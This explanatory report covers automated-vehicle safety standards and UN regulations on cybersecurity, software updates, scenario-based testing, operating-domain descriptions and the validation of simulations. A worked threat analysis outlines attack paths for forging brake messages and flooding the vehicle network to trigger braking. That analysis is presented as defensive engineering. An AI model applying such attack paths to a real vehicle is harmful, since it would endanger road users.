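ISO/PAS 8800's division of the car and the proposals by Salay and colleagues both work best when the AI is one component among many. Some developers instead train a single "end-to-end" model that takes in sensor data and makes the driving decisions. Such a model has no separate pedestrian detector to which engineers could assign a requirement. Researchers may find parts of the network that seem to do that job, but Salay and colleagues noted that retraining on slightly different data can rearrange those parts arbitrarily. In 2017 they recommended that ISO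 26262 should not encourage end-to-end systems.

Developers went ahead with end-to-end systems anyway, and in October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group on automated driving examine them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper, Japan credits these systems with flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because they depend less on detailed maps. It is also concerned that their decisions are hard to inspect, their results hard to reproduce, and the causes of accidents hard to find. Japan suggests that the group first identify the issues, then discuss them and consider special requirements, and only then draft amendments.

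Until then, an end-to-end system, like any other system, needs a safety case to be approved under UN Regulation 185, the 2026 rules for driverless vehicles. Its maker can support that case with extensive testing of the whole vehicle and programmed checks around the model, such as one that uses an independent radar to trigger the brakes. These checks can be fully specified and fall under Part 6. They work well for avoiding a stationary lorry but much less well for judging whether a child on the pavement is about to run.

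### Security: a method and a legal duty

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but vehicles also face attackers, who, unlike faults, adapt to the defences against them. In 2015, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep through its mobile connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In January 2016, SAE published J3061, a voluntary vehicle cybersecurity guidebook that applied the life-cycle approach of ISO 26262 to security.

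ISO and SAE jointly published ISO/SAE 21434 in 2021. It covers security from concept to the scrapping of the vehicle and includes a method for analysing threats. The UN forum adopted Regulation 155 in 2020. To get approval in a country that applies the regulation, a carmaker must run a cybersecurity management system, which the authority or its technical service audits, and must show that each vehicle type is adequately protected.

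SAE supplied the early guidance on vehicle cybersecurity, ISO and SAE jointly wrote the method, ISO/SAE 21434, and UNECE imposed the obligation through Regulation 155. *A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity* (Roberts, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2023) describes ISO/SAE 21434 as the only global standardised approach to building a cybersecurity management system, though Regulation 155 does not require companies to use the standard. China, which is not a party to the 1958 Agreement, was then converting it into a national standard.

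### A threat analysis of the brake messages

An analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 starts from something worth protecting, here the messages that order the car to brake.

| Step | Result for the brake messages |
|---|---|
| Asset | Brake messages, which must be genuine |
| Damage scenario | The car brakes hard on a motorway and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Threat scenario | An attacker sends forged messages |
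| Impact | Severe, because people could die |
| Attack path 1 | Break in through the mobile connection and reach the braking network |
| Attack path 2 | Plug a device into the diagnostic socket |
| Feasibility | Path 1 high, path 2 very low |
| Risk, from 1 to 5 | Path 1 gets 5, path 2 gets 2 |
| Treatment | Reduce the risk from path 1; decide whether to accept path 2 |

The feasibility ratings come from the simplest method in the standard, which is based only on how close the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network and very low for one that needs physical contact. Another permitted method is based on the time, expertise, knowledge and equipment needed. If the remote attack would take several experts many months, that method could give it a low feasibility rating and a risk of 3. Two competent teams can therefore follow the standard and reach different results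 for the same car.

Physical access also deserves more attention in a robotaxi than in a private car, because strangers ride in it unsupervised every day and one of them could leave a device plugged into the socket. The operator might lock the socket or cut it off from the braking network.

For the remote path, the company would add a cryptographic code to every message, so that the controller accepts only messages from the real driving computer. The counter and corruption check that engineers added for safety would not stop an attacker, who can imitate both. Testers would then try to forge and replay messages.

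The safety requirement creates another vulnerability. The controller brakes if it receives no valid message for 50 ms, so an attacker who cannot forge a message could still make the car brake by flooding the network until genuine messages no longer get through. Either the security engineers have to block the flood before it reaches the braking network, or the safety engineers have to provide a second route for the messages. Neither team would find this vulnerability by working only from its own standard.

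ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 differ in what they cover.

| | ISO/SAE 21434 | UN Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Carmakers and suppliers that adopt it | The carmaker, which must also manage risks from its suppliers |
| Servers outside the car | Outside its scope | Included in its list of threats |
| Older designs | Exempt if development began before publication | An easier test for types approved before July 2024 |
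| Outcome | Evidence for customers, auditors or authorities | A certificate for the management system, valid for up to three years, and approval of each type |

Neither the standard nor Regulation 155 gives much detail on testing. Roberts and colleagues found that the standard recommends methods such as fuzzing and penetration testing only in general terms and leaves the details to carmakers, suppliers and test houses, many of which borrow techniques from office computing. Regulation 155 requires the authority to run its own tests and to refuse approval if the carmaker has not tested its protections adequately. Test houses can therefore fail a car, but they have no common procedure for deciding when to do so.

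### Updates after approval

UN Regulation 156, also adopted in 2020, requires an audited management system for software updates. In this case the law came before the ISO standard, ISO 24089 on update engineering, which was published in 2023. The trade associations tried to align the two in their 2024 paper on the regulation's guidance.

Under Regulation 156, a carmaker that wants to send out a retrained pedestrian detector must identify the cars that will receive it, check that it works with their other software, and assess whether it changes anything that the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker must get the approval extended before sending the update, and the software's identification number must change so that inspectors can tell which version a car has. The carmaker must also tell owners about the update. A car that loses power during the update must return to the old version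 or go into a safe state.

ISO 24089 describes the practical work behind the software update duties in UN Regulation 156: the servers, the vehicle's ability to receive updates, the software package and the campaign that distributes it. It also applies to suppliers, but it does not determine whether an approval remains valid after an update. Regulation 156 also covers tractors, which ISO 24089 excludes because it applies only to road vehicles.

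Neither document makes the retrained detector easier to assess. A programmer who changes one line of the brake monitor can work out which tests to repeat, but retraining may change any of the detector's outputs, so the maker has to rerun the whole test set and compare the failures one by one. In September 2026, GRVA, the UN working party, adopted amendments to both regulations on software identification and update provisions, and clarified the scope of Regulation 155.

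### Naming a standard in a regulation

Regulation 155 could have stated that a company following ISO/SAE 21434 meets the regulation's management system requirements. EU product law often works this way. A manufacturer that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the law, but may prove compliance by other means. German rules on driverless vehicles already give ISO 21448 a similar role.

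Naming a standard lets companies know what the authority expects. A small shuttle maker can buy the document and work to it. Suppliers that already follow the standard under contract do not have to produce the same evidence in another form. Authorities in different countries would also judge against the same text, which matters when each has to accept the others' approvals.

One objection to citing ISO standards in regulations is that the standards get revised. If a regulation names the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the regulation will be out of date when the third edition appears. If it names whatever edition is current, a committee that includes the regulated companies can change the law without a vote by governments. ISO/PAS 8800 would be a particularly awkward choice, since a PAS is only temporary. Another objection is cost, since ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for the 57 pages of ISO 26262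 Part 6 alone, while anyone can read a UN regulation for free.

Checking compliance with a process standard is also a poor substitute for assessing the product. A company can complete every step of the threat analysis, choose the more lenient method of rating attack feasibility, and still leave the mobile connection badly protected. If compliance with the standard were enough for approval, the authority would have little ground for refusing it.

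This last objection is the strongest, but it applies much less to the audit of the management system than to the approval of the vehicle, because the auditor examines steps, records and responsibilities. A regulation could accept a named edition of ISO/SAE 21434 as one way to pass the audit, review that edition at fixed intervals, and keep the authority's own tests of the car. Regulation 155 already comes close to this. Its official interpretation document refers to the standard, but only as guidance, so a company that follows the standard still cannot be certain of passing the audit.

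## Testing: scenarios and operating conditions

Code reviews and audits do not show how a car behaves in traffic, so engineers also have to test its driving, which means choosing the situations. Test driving alone would take too long. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) cites an estimate of 11 billion miles (17.7 billion km), and even that distance might not cover every condition that matters.

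In scenario-based testing, engineers list potentially dangerous situations, set ranges for speed, distance and weather, and test the car at chosen points within those ranges. ISO's main standards for this method are the 34500 series.

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 34501:2022 | Vocabulary |
| ISO 34502:2022 | Framework for evaluating safety with scenarios |
| ISO 34503:2023 | Description of the operational design domain (ODD) |
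| ISO 34504:2024 | Categories and tags for scenarios |
| ISO 34505 | Evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases |

A shared vocabulary helps because people describe the same situation in different amounts of detail. Besides logical and concrete scenarios, engineers use functional scenarios, which describe a situation in words, for example "a slower car cuts in from the right". The introduction to ISO's vocabulary standard (2022) recommends taking scenarios from many sources, not only natural driving and known rare cases.

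### How ISO 34502 works

ISO 34502 describes how a company gets from a safety target to a set of test results. ISO (2022) defines a risk factor as a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe, and a critical scenario as one that contains at least one risk factor. A hazardous scenario is one in which harm occurs unless somebody or something other than the automated driving system prevents it. A cut-in on a wet road is therefore critical for every car, but hazardous only for a car whose automated driving system cannot prevent harm by itself.

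The process has seven steps:

1. Set the test objectives, which can come from the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448.
2. Define the range of situations that the system may meet.
3. Identify the risk factors and derive critical scenarios from them.
4. Choose test scenarios that cover the range.
5. Give each test scenario exact values and assign it to a simulator, a test track or the road.
6. Run the tests.
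7. Evaluate the results as a whole.

If the tests reveal a problem, engineers change the system and repeat the affected steps. They can also vary the known dangerous scenarios to look for unknown ones. In this way, the standard supports the search that ISO 21448 requires.

The analysis starts from the road rather than the car. It considers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not the weaknesses of a particular design, so another company or a regulator can reuse it for a different system on the same roads. However, it will not find faults specific to one product, such as the error of the neural network that classified a printed picture of a car as a bed. ISO leaves those to the system analyses in ISO 21448 and ISO 26262.

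ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways and to cars, buses and lorries, so a company testing a robotaxi for city streets has to extend the method on its own. It also excludes misuse, the human-machine interface and cybersecurity, so a Level 3 motorway system could pass every scenario and still fail to wake a sleeping driver. The cybersecurity exclusion is less strict, because the team can still use scenario tests to check whether the car copes with a possible attack that security engineers have identified, such as misleading stickers on a traffic sign.

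### Three kinds of disturbance

The annexes of ISO 34502 group dangerous conditions by whether they disturb perceiving the surroundings, deciding what to do, or controlling the vehicle. The Japanese carmakers' framework uses the same three groups and is free to read, whereas the ISO standard costs 227 Swiss francs (ISO, 2022).

Perception disturbances make a sensor miss something or detect something that is not there. Traffic disturbances come from what other road users do, given the shape of the road and the automated car's own manoeuvre. Vehicle-control disturbances, such as crosswind or a slippery surface, push the car off its path even though its perception and decisions are correct.

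For its traffic scenarios, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association combined four road layouts (plain road, merge, branch and intersection) with the automated car's manoeuvre and the movements of a second vehicle. This gave 58 combinations, 18 of them at intersections. They also allow for a vehicle hidden in front of the car ahead, because the car ahead may swerve and reveal it at the last moment.

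Each combination then needs a range of values that people could reasonably expect to meet. The framework draws these ranges from different sources.

| Disturbance | Source of the foreseeable range | Japanese motorway example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Legal limits, or statistics on weather and light | Authorities close the road when visibility falls below 50 m |
| Traffic | Recordings of real traffic | Combinations of speed and gap above a chosen probability |
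| Vehicle control | Rules on road design, maintenance and speed limits | Friction coefficient of at least 0.3, crosswind below 10 m/s |

To set the range for cut-ins, analysts search recordings from instrumented cars and fixed cameras for every case in which a slower vehicle moves over from the next lane less than 100 metres ahead, with nothing in between. They then estimate how often each combination of speed difference, gap and sideways speed occurs.

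In the Japanese data, the gap varied with the speed difference, so the analysts estimated the joint probability of the two. If drivers leave more room when they are much slower, for instance, treating gap and speed difference as independent would exaggerate how often a very slow car pulls out just ahead. The sideways speed was almost unrelated to either, so the analysts could estimate its probability separately and multiply the two probabilities.

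Combinations above a probability threshold count as reasonably foreseeable. The association says the threshold should reflect considerations such as what society accepts, which traffic recordings cannot show.

The vehicle-control limits depend on the country because they assume that authorities build and maintain roads to a standard. Snow and ice can reduce friction to 0.2 or less, which puts an ordinary winter motorway in Norway outside the Japanese range. If the car cannot stay stable in some condition within the range, the manufacturer has to exclude that condition from the ODD.

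### A cut-in with added disturbances

In number 4 of the 58 combinations, an automated car is driving at 60 km/h on a motorway when a car travelling at 30 km/h in the next lane pulls out 10 metres ahead.

The Japanese method requires the car to avoid a crash in foreseeable and preventable cut-ins, even with an added perception or vehicle-control disturbance. The distance the car needs can be calculated from the reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared in UN Regulation 157's cut-in formula. In an example with both disturbances, spray delays detection by half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.3 limits braking to about 2.9 metres per second squared, so the car needs more distance.

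| Conditions | Distance needed to avoid a crash |
|---|---|
| Dry road, clear view | 8.7 m |
| Dry road, detection half a second late | 12.9 m |
| Slippery road, clear view | 14.7 m |
| Slippery road, detection half a second late | 18.9 m |

With a gap of 10 metres, the car avoids the crash only in the first case. The last two rows are pessimistic, because the 0.3 figure is for a locked wheel and anti-lock brakes usually get more grip. Even so, a car that passed this test on a dry track could fail it in the rain. On the slippery road with a clear view, it would have to pass the slower lane at no more than about 54 km/h to stop closing the gap in time.

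ISO 34502 helps the company decide which conditions to combine and how to derive their ranges, but the company chooses the values. The standard's twelve annexes, including those on the three types of disturbance, are informative, so a company may use another method to find its scenarios.

### The test annex of UN Regulation 157

The same cut-in is one of the tests that a lane-keeping system must pass for approval under UN Regulation 157. The regulation's track-test annex covers six areas:

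- keeping the lane;
- avoiding a road user or object that blocks the lane;
- following another vehicle;
- reacting to a vehicle that cuts in;
- reacting to a stationary obstacle after the vehicle ahead changes lane;
- detecting objects within the sensors' field of view.

The annex describes these tests in words and lets the test house choose the values. For cut-ins, the test house must vary the gap, speed difference and sideways speed. It must include vehicles that brake or accelerate as they move over, and cases where a crash is unavoidable. It records the values it chose so that others can repeat the test.

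The regulation adds a legal duty to run the test and, for some cut-ins, a pass mark. Under the regulation's formula, the car in the example must avoid a crash. The formula does not cover cut-ins in which the other car brakes, although the annex also calls for that test. For those cut-ins, the test house has to judge the result against the general duty to avoid preventable collisions.

The annex does not fix the number of runs or the exact path of the other car. One test house could spend a day testing cut-ins at 10 metres and another could test mostly at 30 metres, and both would have followed the regulation. The current UN text narrows this difference a little with an appendix of guidance on judging how difficult a test is.

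During drafting in January 2020, Japan, Germany, the European Commission's research centre and the industry associations submitted papers on the tests or their thresholds. The result was a minimum set of tests that applies until governments agree on more specific provisions.

### Turning the legal text into files

A simulator cannot run a test described only in words, so BMW wrote the tests as files in ASAM's formats, partly to agree with its partners in a German research project on how to interpret the text. BMW's *OSC ALKS scenarios* contains 15 concrete scenarios from the six areas. Each scenario has a second file with parameter ranges, which software can use to generate further runs.

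To make the scenario files run, BMW had to choose a road, starting positions, speeds and the moment when the other car begins to move. It also limited the files to the planning side of the system and left out light, rain and wind. Anyone who wants to run the wet-road cut-in has to add those conditions first.

A real lane-keeping system also needs a signal to switch on, and that signal differs between manufacturers. BMW describes three solutions: changing the simulator, adding a command to the scenario file, and sending the signal from separate test software. With the third, the scenario and simulator can stay the same for every manufacturer.

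The choice of simulator also mattered. BMW reported that openPASS 0.7, an open-source traffic simulator, could run seven of the 15 scenarios and CARLA 0.9.11 could run four, none of them cut-ins. The simple player esmini could run the cut-ins, but with a basic built-in controller instead of a real product. In openPASS, a model also drove the surrounding cars, so their speeds could differ slightly from those in the scenario file. A difference of a few kilometres per hour can change the result of a cut-in close to the pass mark.

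| Document | What it adds to the cut-in test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34502 | Disturbances to combine with the cut-in and a way to derive ranges | The values, and all roads other than limited-access highways |
| UN Regulation 157 | A legal duty to run the test and a pass mark for steady cut-ins | Speeds, gaps, number of runs and the other car's exact path |
| BMW's files | A road, exact values and ranges that software can read | Weather, sensor behaviour and the signal that starts the system |

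BMW disclaims liability for errors and states that "the legal text is authoritative", so an authority that used the files would still have to check BMW's interpretation of that text. Publishing the files at least allows competitors and test houses to check it too.

Other groups have translated the same tests differently, each interpreting the regulation in its own way. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) takes its values from recorded motorway traffic. Real drivers produced every manoeuvre, so the scenarios are realistic but mostly mild. ASAM's *Feedback to scenario with ID 01b "Swerving_Side_Vehicle"* presents a version of the lane-keeping test written from scratch in OpenSCENARIO 2.0 and opened for comment.

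### Five ways to describe operating conditions

Before choosing scenarios, a company has to state where and under what conditions the system will drive, which is called its operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34501, as quoted by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, defines the ODD almost identically to SAE J3016. Both definitions name kinds of conditions, such as environment, geography and time of day, but give no list of attributes for the company to fill in.

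Several documents offer ways to describe an automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, SAE's industry group, published an ODD lexicon in April 2020, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List*. BSI, the British standards body, issued PAS 1883 the same year. PAS 1883 sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and ISO 34503 later adopted the same three groups. ASAM's OpenODD project focuses on a format that lets a computer check whether given conditions fall inside an ODD.

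A stretch of motorway on a rainy evening, with lorries and patchy mobile coverage, would look like this in each.

| Feature of the road | SAE J3016 | SAE consortium's lexicon | PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rain | Environmental condition | Weather | Environmental conditions |
| Wet asphalt | Roadway characteristic | Road surface conditions | Scenery, as a property of the drivable area |
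| Lorries | Traffic characteristic | Road users | Dynamic elements |
| Patchy mobile coverage | Not in the definition | Connectivity | Environmental conditions |

The descriptions use different labels for rain and lorries but otherwise agree on them. They differ most on mobile coverage, which a company could overlook if it worked only from J3016's definition. They also differ on lighting. J3016 lists time of day, while PAS 1883 records illumination, so a lit tunnel at noon is daytime under J3016 and artificial light under PAS 1883. Cameras are affected by light rather than time of day, so the PAS 1883 attribute is more useful for testing.

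Shared labels can also hide different values. PAS 1883 defines heavy rain as 7.6 to 50 millimetres an hour. In the Japanese framework, driving at 100 km/h is controllable only in rain of up to about 20 millimetres an hour, because tyres may start to aquaplane above that. A company that declares "heavy rain" as part of its ODD would therefore be promising more than the Japanese tests cover. Stating the limit in millimetres an hour would avoid this, but the car must also detect when it reaches the limit. The Japanese framework therefore recommends translating rain into its physical effects, such as weaker sensor signals and lower friction.

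ISO 34503 also defines an "operational domain", a set of conditions that need not be tied to any system. An operator can compare a motorway's operational domain on a given evening with a feature's ODD before sending a car out. The 2026 UN rules do not yet prescribe a common way to describe ODDs, so an authority may receive them in any of these forms.

### Who chooses the scenarios

The manufacturer chooses the scenarios under ISO 34502, and the test house chooses the values under Regulation 157. The Japanese list of scenarios comes from an association of carmakers, whose members have an interest in what it leaves out. For example, it excludes a lorry whose load looks likely to fall. The association argues that anticipating such dangers should be left to competition between companies, and that a uniform test would be inappropriate before anyone knows whether a collision will follow.

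Regulation 157 is stricter on this point. It requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users and gives a load falling from a lorry as an example of an event that should make the system hand over to the driver. A company that tested only the Japanese scenarios would have little evidence that its car slows down early behind a badly loaded lorry.

Governments could settle the choice of test scenarios by keeping a common catalogue. Authorities with few specialists would gain most, and results from different countries would be easier to compare. But a fixed catalogue would go out of date, and manufacturers might design their systems around it. Traffic also differs between countries, so analysts would have to estimate the correlations in the Japanese cut-in data again for German or Indian roads.

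At a workshop in Paris in November 2025, the UN forum moved from the idea of a scenario database to plans for a tool to share information that helps people create scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*. In January 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and several industry bodies supported the plan. Japan had no concerns about the content but questioned the structure, and the United States suggested giving the work to the existing group on automated driving.

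GRVA, the forum's working party on automated vehicles, set up the Task Force on Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information in September 2026. The proposed terms of reference, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI*, bar the task force from proposing a regulatory database or catalogue, requirements for using scenarios, or scenarios for use in regulations. It can recommend how to structure the information, how to manage the exchange and what to publish. It has two years to report and decides by consensus, so one country can block a recommendation.

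Sharing information could still help, because if a car in one country misreads an unusual type of roadworks, authorities elsewhere could ask manufacturers about the same situation. But an authority that receives a safety case under UN Regulation 185 will have no official list of scenarios to compare with the manufacturer's choice.

The minimum set in Regulation 157 may also come to apply to fewer systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes an amendment that would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if an authority had already approved it under the new rules. The manufacturer would then not have to run the six groups of track tests under Regulation 157, although an authority could ask for similar evidence. Until something better exists, an authority could use a public list such as the 58 Japanese combinations as a checklist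 and ask the manufacturer to explain any omissions.

### Measuring coverage

Engineers can easily calculate how much of a given scenario list they have tested. A sample cut-in entry in the Japanese framework lists ten speeds for each car, five lane-change durations, 19 rates of acceleration and three times to collision. That makes 28,500 combinations, so a company that has run 14,250 of them has covered half of the entry. The total still includes impossible combinations, such as those in which the car that cuts in is faster.

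This percentage doesn't account for situations missing from the list. Companies following ISO 21448 are expected to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, but the standard gives neither a method for generating scenarios nor a measure of whether a set is complete. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) reviewed the research to find out whether anyone had filled this gap. They found 892 articles, kept 159 after removing duplicates and irrelevant work, and sorted the methods into five groups.

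| Method | How it produces scenarios | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven (the most common) | Takes them from recorded traffic | Depends on what the recordings contain |
| Optimisation | Searches for values that make the situation worse for the system | Concentrates on a few bad cases |
| Combinational | Combines basic elements systematically | Does not aim at dangerous cases |
| Expert-based | Relies on specialists' knowledge and traffic rules | Too slow for very large numbers |
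| Random | Picks values by chance | Unsystematic |

None of the automated methods covered everything a car might meet on real roads. Missing elements included gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a traffic light with a broken bulb. Most research concentrated on moving road users. Temporary changes such as roadworks and road closures received the least attention.

The review includes only work published before 2023, and the reviewers used their own judgement to decide which scenarios counted as hazardous or unknown. Its negative result applies most strongly to cars meant to drive anywhere, because Birkemeyer and colleagues accept that a method can cover a limited ODD. ISO 34502 covers only limited-access highways, so its goal is more realistic, and a robotaxi company has a harder task than the maker of a motorway system.

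The reviewers recommend combining methods so that a test set is realistic, represents the ODD and includes cases chosen to make the system fail. They also suggest judging a set by mutation testing, in which engineers would put deliberate errors into the driving software, such as a braking distance that is too short, and count how many the scenarios expose. A set that found 95 out of 100 would be better than one that found 60, whatever method produced it. The score would still depend on which errors the engineers thought to plant.

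The Japanese carmakers checked their list in another way, by comparing it with crash data from Germany, the United States and Japan. This is a good test for omissions because the crashes actually happened, but almost all of them involved human drivers. An automated car can also fail in ways that people rarely do, such as braking hard for a reflection, and the comparison gives little information about how well the list covers those failures.

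## Validation: when simulation and road driving count as evidence

Validating an automated car takes more than passing every test on a list. Someone must also judge whether the results hold for traffic situations that aren't on the list, and whether the simulator that produced most of those results matches real driving closely enough.

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer judges when simulation and road driving count as evidence. ASAM's formats leave that judgement to whoever runs the tests. UNECE has a method that combines several sources of evidence, which an outside assessor examines.

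SAE began by surveying what other organisations were doing. *Literature Review of Verification and Validation Activities of Automated Driving Systems* (Wishart, Como et al., 2020) runs to 90 pages and was written for a task force of SAE's On-Road Automated Driving committee, as the first step towards a comprehensive testing method. A summary of common elements and best practices, numbered J3209, was to follow. SAE's website also carries a free best-practice paper by IAMTS, an alliance of testing organisations. *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* sets out four steps for checking simulations against physical tests.

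### The UN's multi-pillar method

UNECE's 2019 framework document suggested combining simulation, track tests and road tests. By March 2020, the UN group on validation had finished the assessment for Regulation 157 and a review of existing methods, according to a slide presentation by Onoda (2021). It then wrote the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM).

WP.29 adopted the NATM master document in June 2021 as a reference for its working groups (GlobalAutoRegs, *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)*, 2021). Guidelines followed in 2022, and a revised version in June 2023, when the chair of GRVA still described the work as "pre-regulatory" (GlobalAutoRegs, *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines*, 2023). In November 2024 WP.29 endorsed a combined text on safety requirements and test methods, meant to inform the 2026 regulations.

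The method has a scenario catalogue and five "pillars" of evidence.

| Part of the method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Which situations the tests cover | Whether the catalogue is complete |
| Simulation | How the system responds to thousands of variations, including deadly ones | Effects that the models leave out |
| Track tests | How the real car behaves in a staged situation that testers can repeat | How it behaves when nobody has staged the traffic |
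| Real-world tests | How the whole car copes with real junctions, weather and people | Its response to rare dangers that don't occur during the test |
| Audit | Whether the company looked for hazards and can support its claims | How well the car drives |
| In-service monitoring | What happens across a fleet after sale | Anything before the public is exposed to the risk |

Siemens, which sells simulation software, notes in a white paper that scenarios become fewer and more realistic as testing moves from simulation to the track and the road. A company might simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van in 10,000 variations, repeat 30 of them with a dummy on a track, and never encounter the situation during the road test. The track results show whether the simulation was right in those 30 cases, and the auditor can ask how the company chose them.

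The EU's 2022 regulation for driverless vehicles divides the physical tests in a similar way. It assigns crossing pedestrians, cut-ins and blocked lanes to the track, and junctions, roundabouts, traffic signs and roadworks to public roads, where tests must not put other road users at risk. One track test checks for excessive caution by limiting braking to 5 metres per second squared when the vehicle meets something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. The European Commission also rules out approval based only on simulations. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests.

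### Who checks the simulator

A simulator that makes driving easier than it is in reality hides failures, while one that makes it harder produces failures that would never happen on the road, and engineers waste time on them. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these effects false confidence and false alarms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They cite earlier work in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and in which only some of the failures found in simulation also occurred on a physical vehicle.

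A survey of 235 studies found that 76% try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% report some way of measuring or checking it. Only 61 studies use more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study might show that its simulated camera images look realistic without showing that the car would get the same test results in simulation as on a road.

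The UN method therefore requires companies to establish a simulation's credibility, meaning how far others can trust it for the purpose it is used for. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) argues that nobody can produce credibility objectively, because it depends on the people who have to be convinced. A company can only give those people reasons to trust the simulation.

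The EU built the same approach into its 2022 regulation. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains the steps for manufacturers and authorities. These steps apply to a "toolchain", the set of programs and models that make up a simulation.

1. **Manage the toolchain.** The company records the version of every program and model, documents the skills of its staff, and traces input data back to the instruments that measured them.
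2. **Describe its purpose and limits.** The company states what the simulation is for, what it assumes, and how much of the approval depends on it. The more depends on it, the more evidence the company needs. It can rate this with the tool confidence levels of ISO 26262 or with a scheme from the American space agency, NASA.
3. **Verify the software.** Engineers check that the code does the intended calculations and that numerical errors are small, for example by shortening the time steps and seeing whether the result changes. They also find out which inputs affect the result most.
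4. **Validate it against reality.** Engineers compare simulated results with measurements, both for single models, such as the radar or the brakes, and for the whole toolchain. They state the range of conditions in which the comparison holds.
5. **Judge the result.** The company can score each part on a scale, such as NASA's from 0 to 4, and has to agree with the authority on what level is enough.

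To validate the whole toolchain, engineers can first reconstruct a recorded drive and compare the simulated sensor data with the real data. Next, they compare the objects that the perception software detected in each. Finally, they let the automated system drive in the simulator and compare its behaviour with the real car's. If the behaviour differs, the earlier comparisons help them tell whether the sensor model caused the difference.

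The assessment relies mostly on what the company reports about itself. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five such frameworks, including the EU's, and finds few ways for anyone else to verify the claims, which matters most when an outside supplier delivers the model. One of the scales that Ciuffo and colleagues recommend includes independent review, but only at its highest level. All five frameworks were designed for single models. A robotaxi simulation might combine tyres from one supplier, a radar from another and traffic from a third, and good scores for each do not show that the combination works.

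### A braking test, simulated and measured

In this example, with invented figures, a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry test track receives a command to brake. Its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and it then slows at 6.0 metres per second squared. In the simulation, the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and the car slows at 6.2 metres per second squared. The speeds, sampled every half second, are as follows.

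| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car (km/h) | 60 | 55.7 | 44.9 | 34.1 | 23.3 | 12.5 | 1.7 |
| Simulation (km/h) | 60 | 53.3 | 42.1 | 31.0 | 19.8 | 8.7 | 0 |

Ciuffo and colleagues list several formulas for comparing such data. The relative error compares single values, such as the peak deceleration. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared difference between the two curves. Another measure uses only the largest difference.

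| Measure | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|
| Deceleration | 3% |
| Speed, root mean square | 2.7 km/h |
| Speed, largest difference | 3.8 km/h |
| Stopping distance (25.7 m instead of 28.1 m) | 9% |

A company would accept this model if it allowed a 5% error in deceleration, but reject it if it allowed a 5% error in stopping distance. If an obstacle is 27 metres away when the brake command arrives, the simulated car stops more than a metre short of it, while the real car hits it at about 13 km/h. Stopping distance is the better measure here because it determines whether the car passes the test.

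The EU regulation sets no general limit on the error. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that simulations vary too much for one set of thresholds to be meaningful, so the manufacturer proposes limits and the authority judges whether they suit the purpose. ISO 11010-1:2022 sorts models of passenger-car dynamics into classes, which helps engineers choose one detailed enough for the manoeuvre but does not establish whether that model is accurate. ISO 19364 (steady cornering) and ISO 19365 (a sudden swerve that tests stability control) set tolerances for the match between simulated and measured results. ISO 22140 covers quick steering inputs. None of these three validation standards covers straight-line braking, so the engineers in the example would have to justify their own limit.

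Statistical tests do not remove the need for a limit on the error. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest assuming that the model is accurate and checking whether the data contradict it. If the model's stopping distance is off by an average of 2.4 metres and the real car's varies with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the usual t-test multiplies the error by the square root of the number of runs and divides by the standard deviation. Three runs give 2.1, well below the critical value of 4.3, so the model passes. Ten runs with the same average error give 3.8, above the critical value of 2.3, so the model fails. The model would therefore be more likely to pass if the company tested less. Limiting the error itself, with a stated margin of uncertainty, avoids this.

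A good match between simulation and a test on a dry track at 60 km/h does not validate the model for a wet motorway. Ciuffo and colleagues ask manufacturers to state how far they apply a model beyond the conditions in which they checked it. They also advise against validating a model with the same scenarios used to tune it, since a close match is then almost guaranteed.

The detail a simulation model needs depends on its purpose. *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*, from the European consumer crash-test programme Euro NCAP, lets carmakers assume perfect perception and simplify the vehicle dynamics. That is good enough for checking when the system triggers braking, but it cannot show that the camera misses pedestrians in dark coats.

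### What the 2026 UN rules require

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their track and road tests are credible, as well as their simulations. This is sensible, because a foam dummy that reflects radar differently from a person can mislead engineers as much as a bad sensor model.

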